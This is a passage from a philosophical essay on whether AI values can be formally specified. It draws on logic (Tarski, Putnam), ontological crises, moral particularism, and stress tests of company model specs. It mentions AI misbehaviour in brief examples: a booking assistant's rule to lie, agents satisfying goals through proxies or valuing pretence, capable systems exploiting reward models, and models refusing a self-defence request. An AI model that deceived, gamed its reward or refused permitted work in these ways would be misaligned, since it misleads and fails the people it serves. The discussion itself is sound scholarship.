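Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, keep the two stages further apart. They take their principles from ethical theory and state them in quantified modal logic, which can express claims about all agents and about what is possible. The AI's rules have the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". From each rule and principle they derive a test proposition, and the action is ethical only if this proposition is true. Suppose a booking assistant has the rule "if a lie would secure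 a table, lie". A principle that everyone must be able to act on the same reasons might yield the test proposition "restaurants would still believe such lies if every assistant told them". Machine learning can help establish whether that is true, but it plays no part in choosing the principles.

Kim and colleagues report gaining a clearer view of how ethical principles and observed facts fit together, but no change in the principles. They exclude observed behaviour as a source of principles because people often behave badly, and no "ought" follows from what they do. There is also a practical reason to exclude it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) discusses a method that infers obligations from observed behaviour, and warns that the method may produce many false ones, of the form "if you visited this place, you ought to visit that one".

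### Does a richer language remove the problem?

Every failure described so far has a remedy. The office can keep a record of its last decision, Ana and Ben can have separate rewards, and Jones can have conditional duties. A defender of strict separation can conclude that people should finish the analysis and then choose a language that can express it. Higher-order logic can express almost anything they are likely to want, although Tarski proved that no sufficiently rich language can define truth for its own sentences.

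The reply is right about what a reward can express, but an agent also has to learn the goal. If each step can go in ten ways, a reward that depends on the last step needs ten values, while one that depends on the last twenty steps may need 10²⁰. The agent will only ever experience a tiny fraction of those sequences. The multi-reward language near the top of the comparison by Subramani and colleagues needs a separate reward function for every combination of a state, an action and a next state, which makes 10 million functions for 1,000 states and 10 actions. Learning isn't always this hard. Skalse and Abate list existing training methods for several goals that an ordinary reward function can't express, and in the fair office the agent only has to remember one decision, though somebody has to know which one.

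Richer languages also make checking harder. A computer can always determine whether a formula of standard deontic logic is valid, but no program can do this for every formula of higher-order logic. The developers of LogiKEy report that this often doesn't prevent useful experiments, but it may be a bigger problem for a machine that has to decide within a second whether an action is permitted. For multidimensional rewards, *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* states when a collection of rewards can capture a task, but gives no algorithm for checking it. Even for single rewards, the efficient procedure of Abel and colleagues requires that rewards can take any numerical value. They proved that a version of the problem with a limited set of reward values is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

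These demands matter to the philosophy when they prevent a team from using the language that its analysis requires. The team then has to use an approximation, and its analysis may not determine which one is least bad. If the makers of Ana and Ben's chatbot can train it only on a weighted sum, they need to know how much of Ana's benefit they may give up for Ben's. The rule about the worse-off user was supposed to make that question unnecessary. The results also count against what Iason Gabriel calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first build the means of loading values into AI and leave others to choose the values later, because the engineers' choice of language has already excluded some values.

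In the office and safety-first examples, a philosopher who already knew the limits of the formal language could have asked the right questions in plain English. Philosophical analysis could then still come before formal specification, and the philosopher would need only a short list of what the language leaves out, such as memory, strict priority and unused abilities. Researchers wrote that list by proving theorems about the languages, and the entries on constraints, caution and abilities are all less than ten years old.

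## What does a formal statement leave open about meaning and truth?

Suppose a team finds a language that can express its whole analysis of benefit, and writes "for every x, if Person(x), then the system benefits x". The rules of the language determine what follows from this formula, but "Person" is only a string of letters, and something else has to connect it to people. Logicians have shown that a formula can supply very little of that connection by itself.

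### Unintended interpretations

Suber's *The Löwenheim-Skolem Theorem* explains that an interpretation is a way of reading marks on paper so that they refer to particular objects, properties and relations. We may intend the sentence "Something benefits each person, and nothing benefits itself" to be about people, but it is also true if "person" means a whole number and "y benefits x" means that y is greater than x. Adding more sentences rules out more of these readings, but some remain whatever we add.

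The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem concerns first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" range over objects but not over sets of objects. Suppose a list of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation with infinitely many objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox*, the sentences are then also true under an interpretation with only countably many objects, which we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. For any larger infinite set, the sentences are also true under some interpretation with exactly as many objects as that set.

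This is surprising because Georg Cantor proved that nobody can number all the real numbers in this way. His proof uses the axioms of set theory, which are first-order sentences. So if those axioms are true under any interpretation, they are true under one with countably many objects, where "the real numbers are uncountable" is also true. This is not a contradiction, because "uncountable" means that no numbering exists, and under that interpretation this means only that no numbering is among its objects.

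The theorem matters little for most specifications because it applies only when there are infinitely many objects. A first-order sentence can state, for example, that a chatbot has exactly seventeen users. Someone who needs to distinguish between sizes of infinity can use second-order logic, in which "all" and "some" can range over sets of objects as well as objects. Ernst Zermelo showed in 1930 that the second-order axioms of set theory rule out the countable interpretations.

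Hilary Putnam's permutation argument has a much wider scope, because it applies to any number of objects and a stronger logic doesn't block it. Suppose a company's records state that Ana and Ben benefited from a chatbot and that Dev didn't. Ben and Dev wear glasses, and Ana doesn't. If we read "Ana" as a name for Ben, "Ben" as a name for Dev, "Dev" as a name for Ana, and "benefited from a chatbot" as "wears glasses", all three statements are still true, though none of them is about what we intended.

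That example depends on a coincidence about glasses, but Putnam gave one that doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) describes his invented words "cat*" and "mat*", and what they refer to depends on the circumstances. If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, as in our world, cats* are cherries and mats* are trees. If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, cats* are cats and mats* are mats. If no cat is on a mat, cats* are cherries and mats* are quarks, and no cherry is on a quark. "A cat* is on a mat*" is therefore true in exactly the possible worlds where "A cat is on a mat" is true. So we could settle which sentences would be true in each possible circumstance without settling what any word refers to.

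### What could fix reference?

According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, Putnam thought the conclusion that "cat" might refer to cherries was absurd, and he used it against metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is independently of how anyone thinks about it. Many realists reply that reference depends on more than the truth of sentences. On a causal account, for example, "cat" refers to cats because people's dealings with cats led them to use the word as they do.

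Putnam answered that "cats cause people to use the word 'cat'" is "just more theory", another sentence whose words we can reinterpret. Michael Devitt and David Lewis objected that a causal account requires the causes to exist, not that we add a sentence about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this something of a stand-off, but for someone building a robot, Devitt and Lewis seem to have the stronger argument, because a robot's camera responds to the cat in front of it however anyone interprets the word "cause" in the manual.

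The engineer still has to choose among causes. A cat in the kitchen reflects light, the light produces a pattern of pixels, and the pattern activates the robot's symbol for a cat. The symbol could stand for the cat or for the pattern, and a robot with the goal of keeping a cat in view might satisfy itself with a photograph if it stands for the pattern. (The researcher who tried to program Alice's wish for an apple ran into this gap.)

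Lewis also proposed dividing classes of things into natural and arbitrary ones, as van Fraassen (1997) explains in *Putnam's Paradox*. Cats are a natural class and cats* are not, so "cat" refers to cats. This helps more with animals and minerals than with values, because people drew the boundaries of "consent" and "medical advice" for their own purposes, and there may be several equally natural places to draw them.

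### "Assert only truths"

Suppose the team also wants its chatbot to be honest, and writes "for every sentence s, if the system asserts s, then True(s)". Someone then has to define "True", and an adequate definition must satisfy Tarski's convention T, which requires it to imply every statement of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (Tarski, 1944) explains that no consistent language can contain such a definition for all its own sentences if it obeys ordinary logic and can describe those sentences.

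The proof is based on the liar paradox. Suppose someone writes on a whiteboard, "The only sentence on this whiteboard is not true." If the sentence is true, then it isn't true, and if it isn't true, then it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) points out that calling the sentence neither true nor false doesn't resolve the paradox. A sentence that is neither is not true, so the sentence on the whiteboard would be true.

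In a formal language, we can refer to formulas by numbering them. Let F(x) be the formula "If you put the number x into formula number x, the resulting sentence is not true." Suppose F(x) is formula number 500. Putting 500 into it gives the sentence F(500), which means that the result of putting 500 into formula number 500 is not true. But that result is F(500) itself, so by convention T, F(500) is true if and only if it isn't true. Everything in F except "true" can be expressed in arithmetic, so no arithmetical formula can define truth for all the sentences of arithmetic.

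Tarski also showed that we can define truth for one language in a second, richer language, which he called a metalanguage. To define truth for the metalanguage, we need an even richer language. The same holds for reference, so a language of this kind can't define what all its own terms refer to.

Michael Resnik used this result to argue against Putnam, whose argument depends on the assumption that a theory can express every condition we might place on its interpretation. One such condition is that the interpretation makes all the theory's sentences true, and by Tarski's theorem a sufficiently rich, consistent theory can't express that condition.

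The restriction is mild for a medical chatbot, because sentences about doses and side effects don't contain the word "true", so a definition in a richer language covers them. Problems arise with sentences such as "Everything I have told you today is true", which applies to itself. If one chatbot asserts "The other system's answer is true" and the other asserts "The other system's answer is not true", the rule can't be applied consistently to either answer. But the rule doesn't require a chatbot to assert every truth, so the designers can tell it not to make such statements.

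A more serious problem with the rule is that even a perfect definition of truth wouldn't help the chatbot determine whether a new drug is safe. The chatbot can only assert what its evidence supports, so the team has to replace the rule with one about evidence. They can discover this without knowing any logic.

### Ways round the theorem

One response is to use several words for truth. "True₁" applies to sentences that don't mention truth, "true₂" to sentences that may contain "true₁", and so on. This prevents the paradox, but a speaker must know which word to use. If a chatbot tells a patient "What your pharmacist said is true", the right word depends on whether the pharmacist used "true" herself, and the chatbot may not know.

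*Truth*, a book chapter on Saul Kripke's work, describes his 1970s account of how a truth predicate can apply to sentences that contain it. Kripke builds up the meaning of "true" in stages. At the start, the word applies to nothing. We then apply it to sentences that we can judge without it, such as "Snow is white", then to sentences about those, and so on until no further sentence gains a truth value. The chatbot's remark about the pharmacist gets its value once her own remarks have theirs, and nobody has to choose a level beforehand. The liar sentence never gets one. However, the language can't contain an expression for "not true" that also covers sentences without a value, because the paradox would then return.

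Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász instead considered a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. Their main requirement was that if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two values, the system is certain that it does. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

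The sentence "The probability of this sentence is below 50%" shows a limit on what the system can be certain of. If the system gave the sentence 30%, it would be certain that the probability was between 20% and 40%, and therefore that the sentence was true, which would make the probability 100%. If it gave the sentence 70%, it would be certain that the sentence was false, which would make the probability 0%. The only consistent value is exactly 50%. The system is then certain that the probability lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, or within any narrower range around 50%, but gives only a 50% chance to its being below 50%. It can be certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not of their exact values.

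Christiano and his co-authors proved that such an assignment exists but didn't give a way to calculate it. A later paper, *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, adapts Kripke's construction to probabilities. These results help an AI reason about its own reliability, but they don't connect the term "Person" to people.

### Do the theorems show that values can't be formalised?

Neither Tarski's theorem nor Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems support the claim that mathematics can't capture human values, though people sometimes cite them as proof. Tarski's theorem is about truth for an entire language and a few closely related notions. A language that can't define its own truth can still define "prime number", and nothing in the theorem suggests that benefit resembles truth in the relevant way. Tarski also formalised truth itself, in a richer language than the one he was describing.

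Gödel proved that if a consistent formal system contains enough arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms, some arithmetical sentences can be neither proved nor refuted in it. Yet arithmetic is one of the most successfully formalised subjects. A formal theory of benefit that included arithmetic would also leave some sentences undecided, but those sentences might have nothing to do with anyone's welfare, and an analysis in plain English leaves questions open too.

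Someone who analysed honesty as "assert only truths", with a single notion of truth for all sentences, has to revise the analysis. A defender of strict separation can point out that the ancient Greeks found the liar paradox in ordinary language, though it took formal work to show how many languages the paradox affects and what a language needs in order to avoid it.

### Diamonds in a new world model

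A goal can also lose its meaning when an agent learns something. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its world model with one based on quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, because the agent can't plan until it has worked out what its goal means in the new model.

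MIRI's diamond-making AI defined diamond in terms of atoms from the start. Suppose instead that a jeweller owns an AI with an eighteenth-century view of matter. Its world model has variables for substances such as diamond, graphite and glass, and its utility is the number of kilograms of diamond in his vault. Then it learns that everything is made of atoms. The new model has no variable called "diamond", but several candidates could replace it. The vault contains 2 kg of mined diamond, 3 kg of laboratory-grown diamond, 5 kg of cubic zirconia (a clear stone that contains no carbon) and 90 kg of graphite (another form of carbon).

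| What "diamond" might become | Amount in the vault |
|---|---|
| Carbon | 95 kg |
| Hard, clear, sparkling stones | 10 kg |
| Crystals of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours each | 5 kg |
| The same crystals, if they formed underground | 2 kg |

If the AI chooses "carbon", it will fill the vault with graphite. The old model already distinguished diamond from graphite, which is a good reason not to choose "carbon". It may also rule out cubic zirconia, if it included the fact that diamonds burn at high temperatures. But it doesn't distinguish mined diamonds from laboratory ones. If the jeweller makes saw blades, either kind will do, but if his customers pay for mined stones, he needs those. He never had to decide which he meant, because his AI's old model contained no laboratory diamonds.

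According to causal accounts of reference, "diamond" refers to anything with the same structure as the mined carbon crystals that led people to use the word, including laboratory diamonds. That may be right about the word, but the jeweller may still not want laboratory diamonds.

De Blanc proposed a mechanical way to translate an agent's goals from an old model to a new one. Each model has a set of hidden states, probabilities for how the agent's actions change the state, and probabilities for what the agent observes in each state. A computer looks for a map from the new model's states to the old model's, and another map back, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The agent then values each new state according to the old states it corresponds to.

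He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map the computer found in ten attempts matches each end with the corresponding old end, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It divides the middle position about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as one would hope.

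A small change to the example makes the translation less certain. Suppose the owner wanted the agent in the third of the four positions. Under the same map, the fourth of the five positions is worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5, so the agent will stand one step from the right-hand end. But she may have wanted it two steps from a door on the left, which is now the middle position. In the four-position corridor these were the same place, so we can't tell from her original goal which she meant.

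De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. It also has a problem like the one in Putnam's argument. Suppose a user produces the same observations and responds to the agent's actions in the same way whether she is content or only pretending to be. A map that swaps the two states then scores the same as one that doesn't, so the agent may come to value the pretence. De Blanc considered defining goals entirely by what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes, but he rejected this because we care about the world, and the agent's perceptions are only a proxy for it.

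### Valuing what nobody observes

John Wentworth set out the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). In his account, the parts of a person's world model feel to her like pointers to real things, but it is hard to say which things, if any, they point to. He argued that people's values depend mostly on latent variables, which are things we infer rather than observe directly. For example, we want a missing friend to be happy even if we never find out whether she is. An AI can't learn such values just by asking us to rank pictures of possible worlds. If we give low ranks to worlds where the news shows mass graves, it may learn that we prefer mass killings to go unreported. Our behaviour also doesn't show how much we value the happiness of people whom our choices never affect.

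An AI should therefore aim at the things themselves, not at our beliefs about them. But some of our latent variables may not correspond to anything. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. A causal account doesn't help here, because creaking floorboards may well cause people to talk about ghosts, and the person doesn't want an AI to look after floorboards.

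The AI must therefore choose between the person's world model, which may predict badly, and a better one, in which the things she values may not be defined. Wentworth thought that some concepts avoid this problem. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree tells us something about others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to recognise them. His suggestion resembles Lewis's appeal to natural classes and has the same weakness. An alien seems more likely to have a concept of a tree than to have our concept of a fair hearing.

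Modern language models offer some hope, because they learn from human writing and use words such as "diamond" and "benefit" much as people do. If a model contains something that corresponds to a human concept, engineers could use it to specify a system's goal. They would still have to connect the goal to it and check that they had found the right thing. If they look inside a model for whatever marks a statement as true, they might instead find what marks it as widely believed, since the two coincide in most examples. Engineers can tell them apart only by using cases in which most people are mistaken, and for those they need to know the truth independently. It is also not enough for the model's concepts to have the same relations to one another as ours, because Putnam's shuffled interpretations preserve all such relations.

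### Does this work have to wait for the formal model?

Some of this work can be done early. The jeweller can explain what he wants diamonds for, and a team can collect clear cases of benefit and explain what makes them clear. Without this work, nobody could choose sensibly between the rows of the table. But a term can't be matched with part of a world model until that model exists, and de Blanc's method requires two models.

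A defender of strict separation can reply that this matching is engineering, because the concept of diamond stays the same and the engineers only have to find diamonds in the new model. The reply is convincing for graphite, which the jeweller would have rejected at once. It is less convincing for laboratory diamonds, because he has to decide something his original concept didn't settle. He could have avoided this surprise by asking for "stones hard enough for saw blades", but then the AI would need to know what counts as hard.

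The same could happen with benefit. Suppose the team's analysis requires a user to be satisfied, and a better model of the mind turns out to have separate variables for wanting and enjoying. A careful analyst could have asked which one mattered because English already distinguishes the two, but she couldn't have asked this about variables that no language had yet distinguished.

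## Can AI values be stated in ordinary language and never formalised?

Strict separation, loose separation and joint development all assume that people will eventually write a formal statement of the values they want an AI to have. Some philosophers think that nobody can write such a statement for moral values. If they are right, there is no formal stage for the analysis to precede. A formal stage may also be unnecessary, since companies that make chatbots already rely heavily on documents in plain English.

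### Kindness and the rulebook

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that nobody can reduce a mature moral outlook to a set of rules. His example is kindness. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, but a rule such as "avoid hurting people's feelings" doesn't capture what she notices. Suppose she has to choose between two candidates for a promotion, one who has earned it and a friend who will be upset not to get it. The first candidate's right to the promotion matters more than the friend's feelings, and someone who couldn't see this would be soft rather than kind. Kindness therefore requires a sense of fairness. McDowell thinks all the virtues depend on one another in this way, so writing the rules for kindness would mean writing the rules for all of morality.

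McDowell doubts that anyone could fully capture a moral view in rules. He thinks that however subtle the rules are, there will be cases where applying them mechanically seems wrong even to the person who wrote them. She need not have changed her mind, because a general formula may never have been able to capture her view. McDowell takes this premise from Aristotle and offers little direct proof of it. He puts more effort into arguing against one reason to doubt it, the idea that anyone who judges consistently must be following some rule, whether or not she can state it.

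He supports this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 up to 1000. Then he writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is carrying on as before. Nothing the pupil had written or said ruled this out, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many rules. We expect people to write 1002 because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and finding a rule in their heads would add nothing to our confidence. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, depending on it openly does not make ethics less rational. An argument about a hard moral case may end with "Don't you see?" and still be an appeal to reason.

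McDowell also rejects the idea that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. In his view, when a brave person pulls a child out of a river, the danger is "silenced", meaning that in this situation it gives her no reason to stay on the bank, not just a weaker one. A reward function that gives the rescue +10 and the danger −3 ranks the right action highest but, on this account, misdescribes her judgement. An engineer may not mind, as long as the action is right. The engineer could also give danger a weight of zero in such cases, but would then have to specify which cases those are.

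The strongest reply, made by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, is that people have finite minds and learn morality from a limited number of examples. Suppose we judge that someone acted wrongly because she broke a promise. Then we learn that she did it to save a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that it led to many other deaths, and we change our minds back. Our judgement depends on how the act is described. If it did so in no regular way, it is hard to see how anyone could learn from examples how to judge new cases. Whatever a finite brain can learn should have a finite description.

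McDowell answers that explaining how a pupil guesses a universal formula from a few examples is no easier than explaining how she goes on correctly. Given a common human nature, he says, examples can sharpen her sense of which situations are alike, without any guessing. He may be right about the pupil, but this doesn't rule out a formula that fits what she does. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting a rule, yet linguists can still write rules of grammar. McDowell's explanation also relies on a shared human nature, which an AI may lack. A child will usually take "and so on" as we meant it, but a machine trained on the same few examples of adding 2 might follow 1000 with 1004.

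### Reasons that depend on the case

Jonathan Dancy's particularism holds that moral thought does not depend on a suitable supply of principles. Its main premise is that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. For example, borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but it gives me no reason at all if I find out that you stole the book from the library.

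Dancy argues that reasons outside ethics work the same way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the fact that an object looks red to me is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same fact is a reason to believe the object is blue. Particularists think it would be strange if only moral reasons had a different logic. They regard principles as crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need and that might lead her into mistakes.

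Dancy's example of the borrowed book counts against any scoring rule that gives returning a borrowed book 5 points in every case, but not against a rule that gives 5 points if the lender owns the book and 0 otherwise. Selim Berker's teaching notes, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), describe adding such conditions as the most promising way to resist Dancy's examples. On this view, the full reason was always that I borrowed a book you rightfully own. Dancy replies that if we keep adding conditions, the reason will grow to include nearly everything about the situation, and the resulting principle will be useless for deciding what to do. Berker doubts this because it is hard to think of more than three or four relevant conditions for any one case.

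Even if a consideration matters in some cases and not in others, a principle may determine which. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) explains that Kant arguably thought a person's happiness counts in favour of an action when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise.

Richard Holton offered a compromise. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other moral principle overrides this one, given the facts. Every correct moral judgement then has a principle behind it, but no finite set of principles covers them all. People can use this version if they are good at noticing when something else matters. A computer can't evaluate "that's it" without a list of everything that might override the rule, and if Holton is right, an engineer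 could never finish that list.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge think the list must be finite. They argue that a wise person, who judges reliably in a full range of new situations, could do so only if a limited number of considerations, affected by a limited number of conditions, determined the answers. Critics respond that nobody is that wise, and that even good judges may fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances. If the critics are right, people's moral skill is evidence of a pattern only in fairly familiar situations, and an AI that changes how people live may put them in situations that are much less familiar.

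### Giant cats and new kinds of mother

Waismann's idea of open texture is about words in general. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his example of a cat in the next room. If the animal later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, neither the way people use "cat" nor the facts about the animal would settle whether it was a cat. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. We can make "tall" more exact by choosing a height, say 1.835 metres, because we know where the unclear cases are, but we can't do the same for cases that nobody has imagined.

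Until surrogacy, people could assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, so they didn't have to decide which of these made her the "mother". The word "user" may be becoming ambiguous in the same way. The person who typed a question to a chatbot used to be the one who read the answer, and was usually the one it affected. But if a man has his AI agent ask a pharmacy's chatbot about his father's prescription, the agent receives the answer, the son requested it, and the father takes the pills. The instruction "benefit the user" leaves unclear which of them the chatbot should benefit.

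One reply is that science will settle the hard cases. Waismann thought that even "gold" had open texture, but on the causal account of reference that many philosophers now accept, the word covers anything with gold's atomic number. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this but point out that people classify things for many purposes, as when a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a botanist groups them with oranges. Science is less likely to settle what counts as a "user" or as "consent". Ben-Yami (2025) also objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Perhaps something determines whether the giant creature is a cat, and we just don't know what. That is harder to believe about "mother", since we can know all the biology and still have to decide what to say.

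None of this favours plain English over mathematics, because all of Waismann's examples are ordinary words. When a new case appears, people can decide it, let the word have two meanings, or coin a term such as "gestational mother", and they can revise a formal definition to match. The two differ before anyone notices the problem. If a hospital's database defines a mother as the woman who gave birth, it will return the surrogate's name every time, whereas a clerk who works from the plain word might stop and ask. Plain language is safer in such cases only when its reader has the sense to question how the word applies.

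### Specifications that stop changing

One can also argue against fixed specifications without claiming that nobody can formalise values. Suppose a company trains a reward model for a chatbot on people's ratings and then freezes the reward model. The ratings record what people approved of, and their approval may have been mistaken. Raters' values also conflict, so a single score has to suppress some of them. Once in use, the chatbot may change people's lives in ways the ratings never covered, for instance by enabling new kinds of manipulation. These problems make one another worse if the reward model can't be corrected, and a more capable system will be better at finding the gap between what the model rewards and what people care about.

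The same argument applies to a constitution in plain English that nobody revises. An instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what a chatbot should do when the two conflict. Training then produces some balance between them that even the designers can't easily identify. Someone who accepts the argument can still think that a formal statement of values is possible, as long as people can keep changing it.

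Some who argue this way think regular updates aren't enough, because the system pursues a fixed target between them. They want a system that can revise its own moral concepts through its dealings with people. Nobody has shown how to build one. People might manipulate it, its values might drift, and the rules its overseers use to check it could also go out of date. Frequent updates may well be enough for most purposes. Laws also stay fixed between amendments, and in both cases how much this matters depends on how much harm can happen before the next change.

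Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values do not define a unique, static target for AI. People's values differ, conflict and change, partly because of AI. For example, people who deal with AI agents every day may come to accept giving them more authority, and so judge the agents by a different standard. Großmann concedes that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Neither disagreement nor change prevents people from stating values formally, because they can write different utility functions for different groups and replace them when opinions change.

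Writing even a narrow formal target takes judgement. Großmann gives the example of a 2016 effort to remove bias from a program's numerical representation of words. The researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". The method was mathematical, but somebody had to decide which links were stereotypes.

Großmann also gives a reason for writing the target down beforehand. If an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, its makers would have been delighted. If transformers later caused great harm, people might say the AI had been misaligned, although nothing about it had changed. To prevent this, people have to judge a system against a target they fixed before they saw the results. The target can be written in plain English, but the vaguer the text, the easier it is to reinterpret afterwards.

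### What the companies write down

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a written constitution. Its researchers published a method in 2022 in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and then trains on the revisions. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 mostly explains what the company wants and why, and leaves Claude to judge how to apply this to particular cases. It also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic expects to keep revising the document. Using judgement for most decisions, and rules where a single mistake could be disastrous, fits a moderate reading of Dancy.

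OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times since 2024, has more specific rules. It tells models to assume that users have good intentions, to take an objective point of view, and to respect the limits in its "Stay in bounds" section. It also says that a model may politely push back, as a conscientious employee would, when a request goes against the user's interests. Some of its guidance comes as examples, such as one in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company and the model should write it without raising moral concerns. McDowell thought people learn morality in a similar way, from a few cases with some explanation and an implied "and so on". Researchers can test whether models extend the examples as OpenAI intended.

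### Testing the Model Spec

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests on which written principles conflict or give no guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user about to address his company's board wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. They also produced versions in which the user leaned strongly towards one value. They ended up with more than 410,000 requests and concentrated on about 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another.

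Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, a language model described possible answers on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and each real answer received the score of the description it matched best. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. If six models score 6 and the other six score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5, which they counted as high. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and more than 70,000 requests divided most of the models.

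They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three models from different companies read the whole Spec and judged each answer by majority vote. In the table, an answer fails if the judges thought it broke the Spec or couldn't tell whether it did.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
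| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues reason that if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. This is only partly convincing, because requests with at least one failing answer also became more common, rising from 24% in the first sample to 82% in the last, so the requests in the last sample may be harder. Models trained by one company may also share the same weaknesses. The percentages are also weak evidence about ordinary use, since the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict.

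The individual cases are more informative. Some requests were for information that could be dangerous but has legitimate research uses, and that the Spec's "Stay in bounds" section didn't mention. Refusing conflicted with the Spec's rule to assume good intentions, and answering with its emphasis on safety. Another request was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model stressed fairness and another the market. The judges decided that neither answer was objective, though it isn't clear what an objective answer would have been.

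The Spec also had gaps. When a user wanted to make a weapon for self-defence out of household items, every OpenAI model refused. Some models suggested safer means of protection while others offered no alternative, but the judges passed them all. The Spec apparently gave the judges no reason to prefer the more helpful refusals.

One example is less persuasive. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between the Spec's accuracy requirement and its instruction to present views from any part of a spectrum of opinion. But a model might satisfy both rules by writing the essay and making clear that the evidence is against it, so the models may just have failed to follow the Spec.

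The judges often disagreed too. Each pair agreed on between 68% and 77% of the answers, and Fleiss' kappa, which like Cohen's corrects for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. The results therefore depend on how many judges must object for an answer to fail. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five answers failed on 9.7% of requests by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

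One of these disagreements concerned a parent's request for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change. A model wrote one that contained nothing false. OpenAI's o3 passed it for that reason, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out such well-established theories made it less accurate. The Spec required accuracy but did not specify whether an omission can violate it. Philosophers have long asked whether a person can deceive by leaving things out, so a careful analyst could have raised the question about the Spec, but it took an automated search to find it.

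Tests can also reveal effects that no one would predict from reading a text. Großmann describes a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Claude's constitution. Organisations of several models achieved business goals more effectively than single models, but their solutions followed the constitution's ethical principles less well.

### Can tests do the work of formalisation?

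Formalising a value was supposed to force people to make decisions they had put off and to expose conflicts they had missed. Large-scale testing does some of both, even for ideas that nobody knows how to formalise, such as misleading by omission. A company can test its written account of an AI's values, clarify the principle that caused trouble, add an example and test again. This resembles developing the analysis and the formal specification together, except that the model's behaviour takes the place of the specification. If McDowell is right, the company will never finish adding to the text, but it may still improve it.

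But a test can't show that a conflict is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues call some of the clashes in the Spec logical inconsistencies, but they had only five answers to each request, and a sixth might have complied. Chouldechova's formula for risk scores, by contrast, covers every possible tool. Disagreement also does little to reveal mistakes that all the models make. If every model had the same wrong idea of consent, their scores would be close together and the request would look unproblematic. Judges trained on similar text might also miss the mistake.

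The tests also required some formalisation. To compare the answers, Zhang and colleagues had to turn "favours this value" into a number from 0 to 6 and choose a threshold for high disagreement. Companies do something similar when they train a model on a written text, because a grader has to turn each judgement of an answer into a training signal, so somebody has to decide how to score answers against the values even though the values themselves may stay in English.

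### The function inside the model

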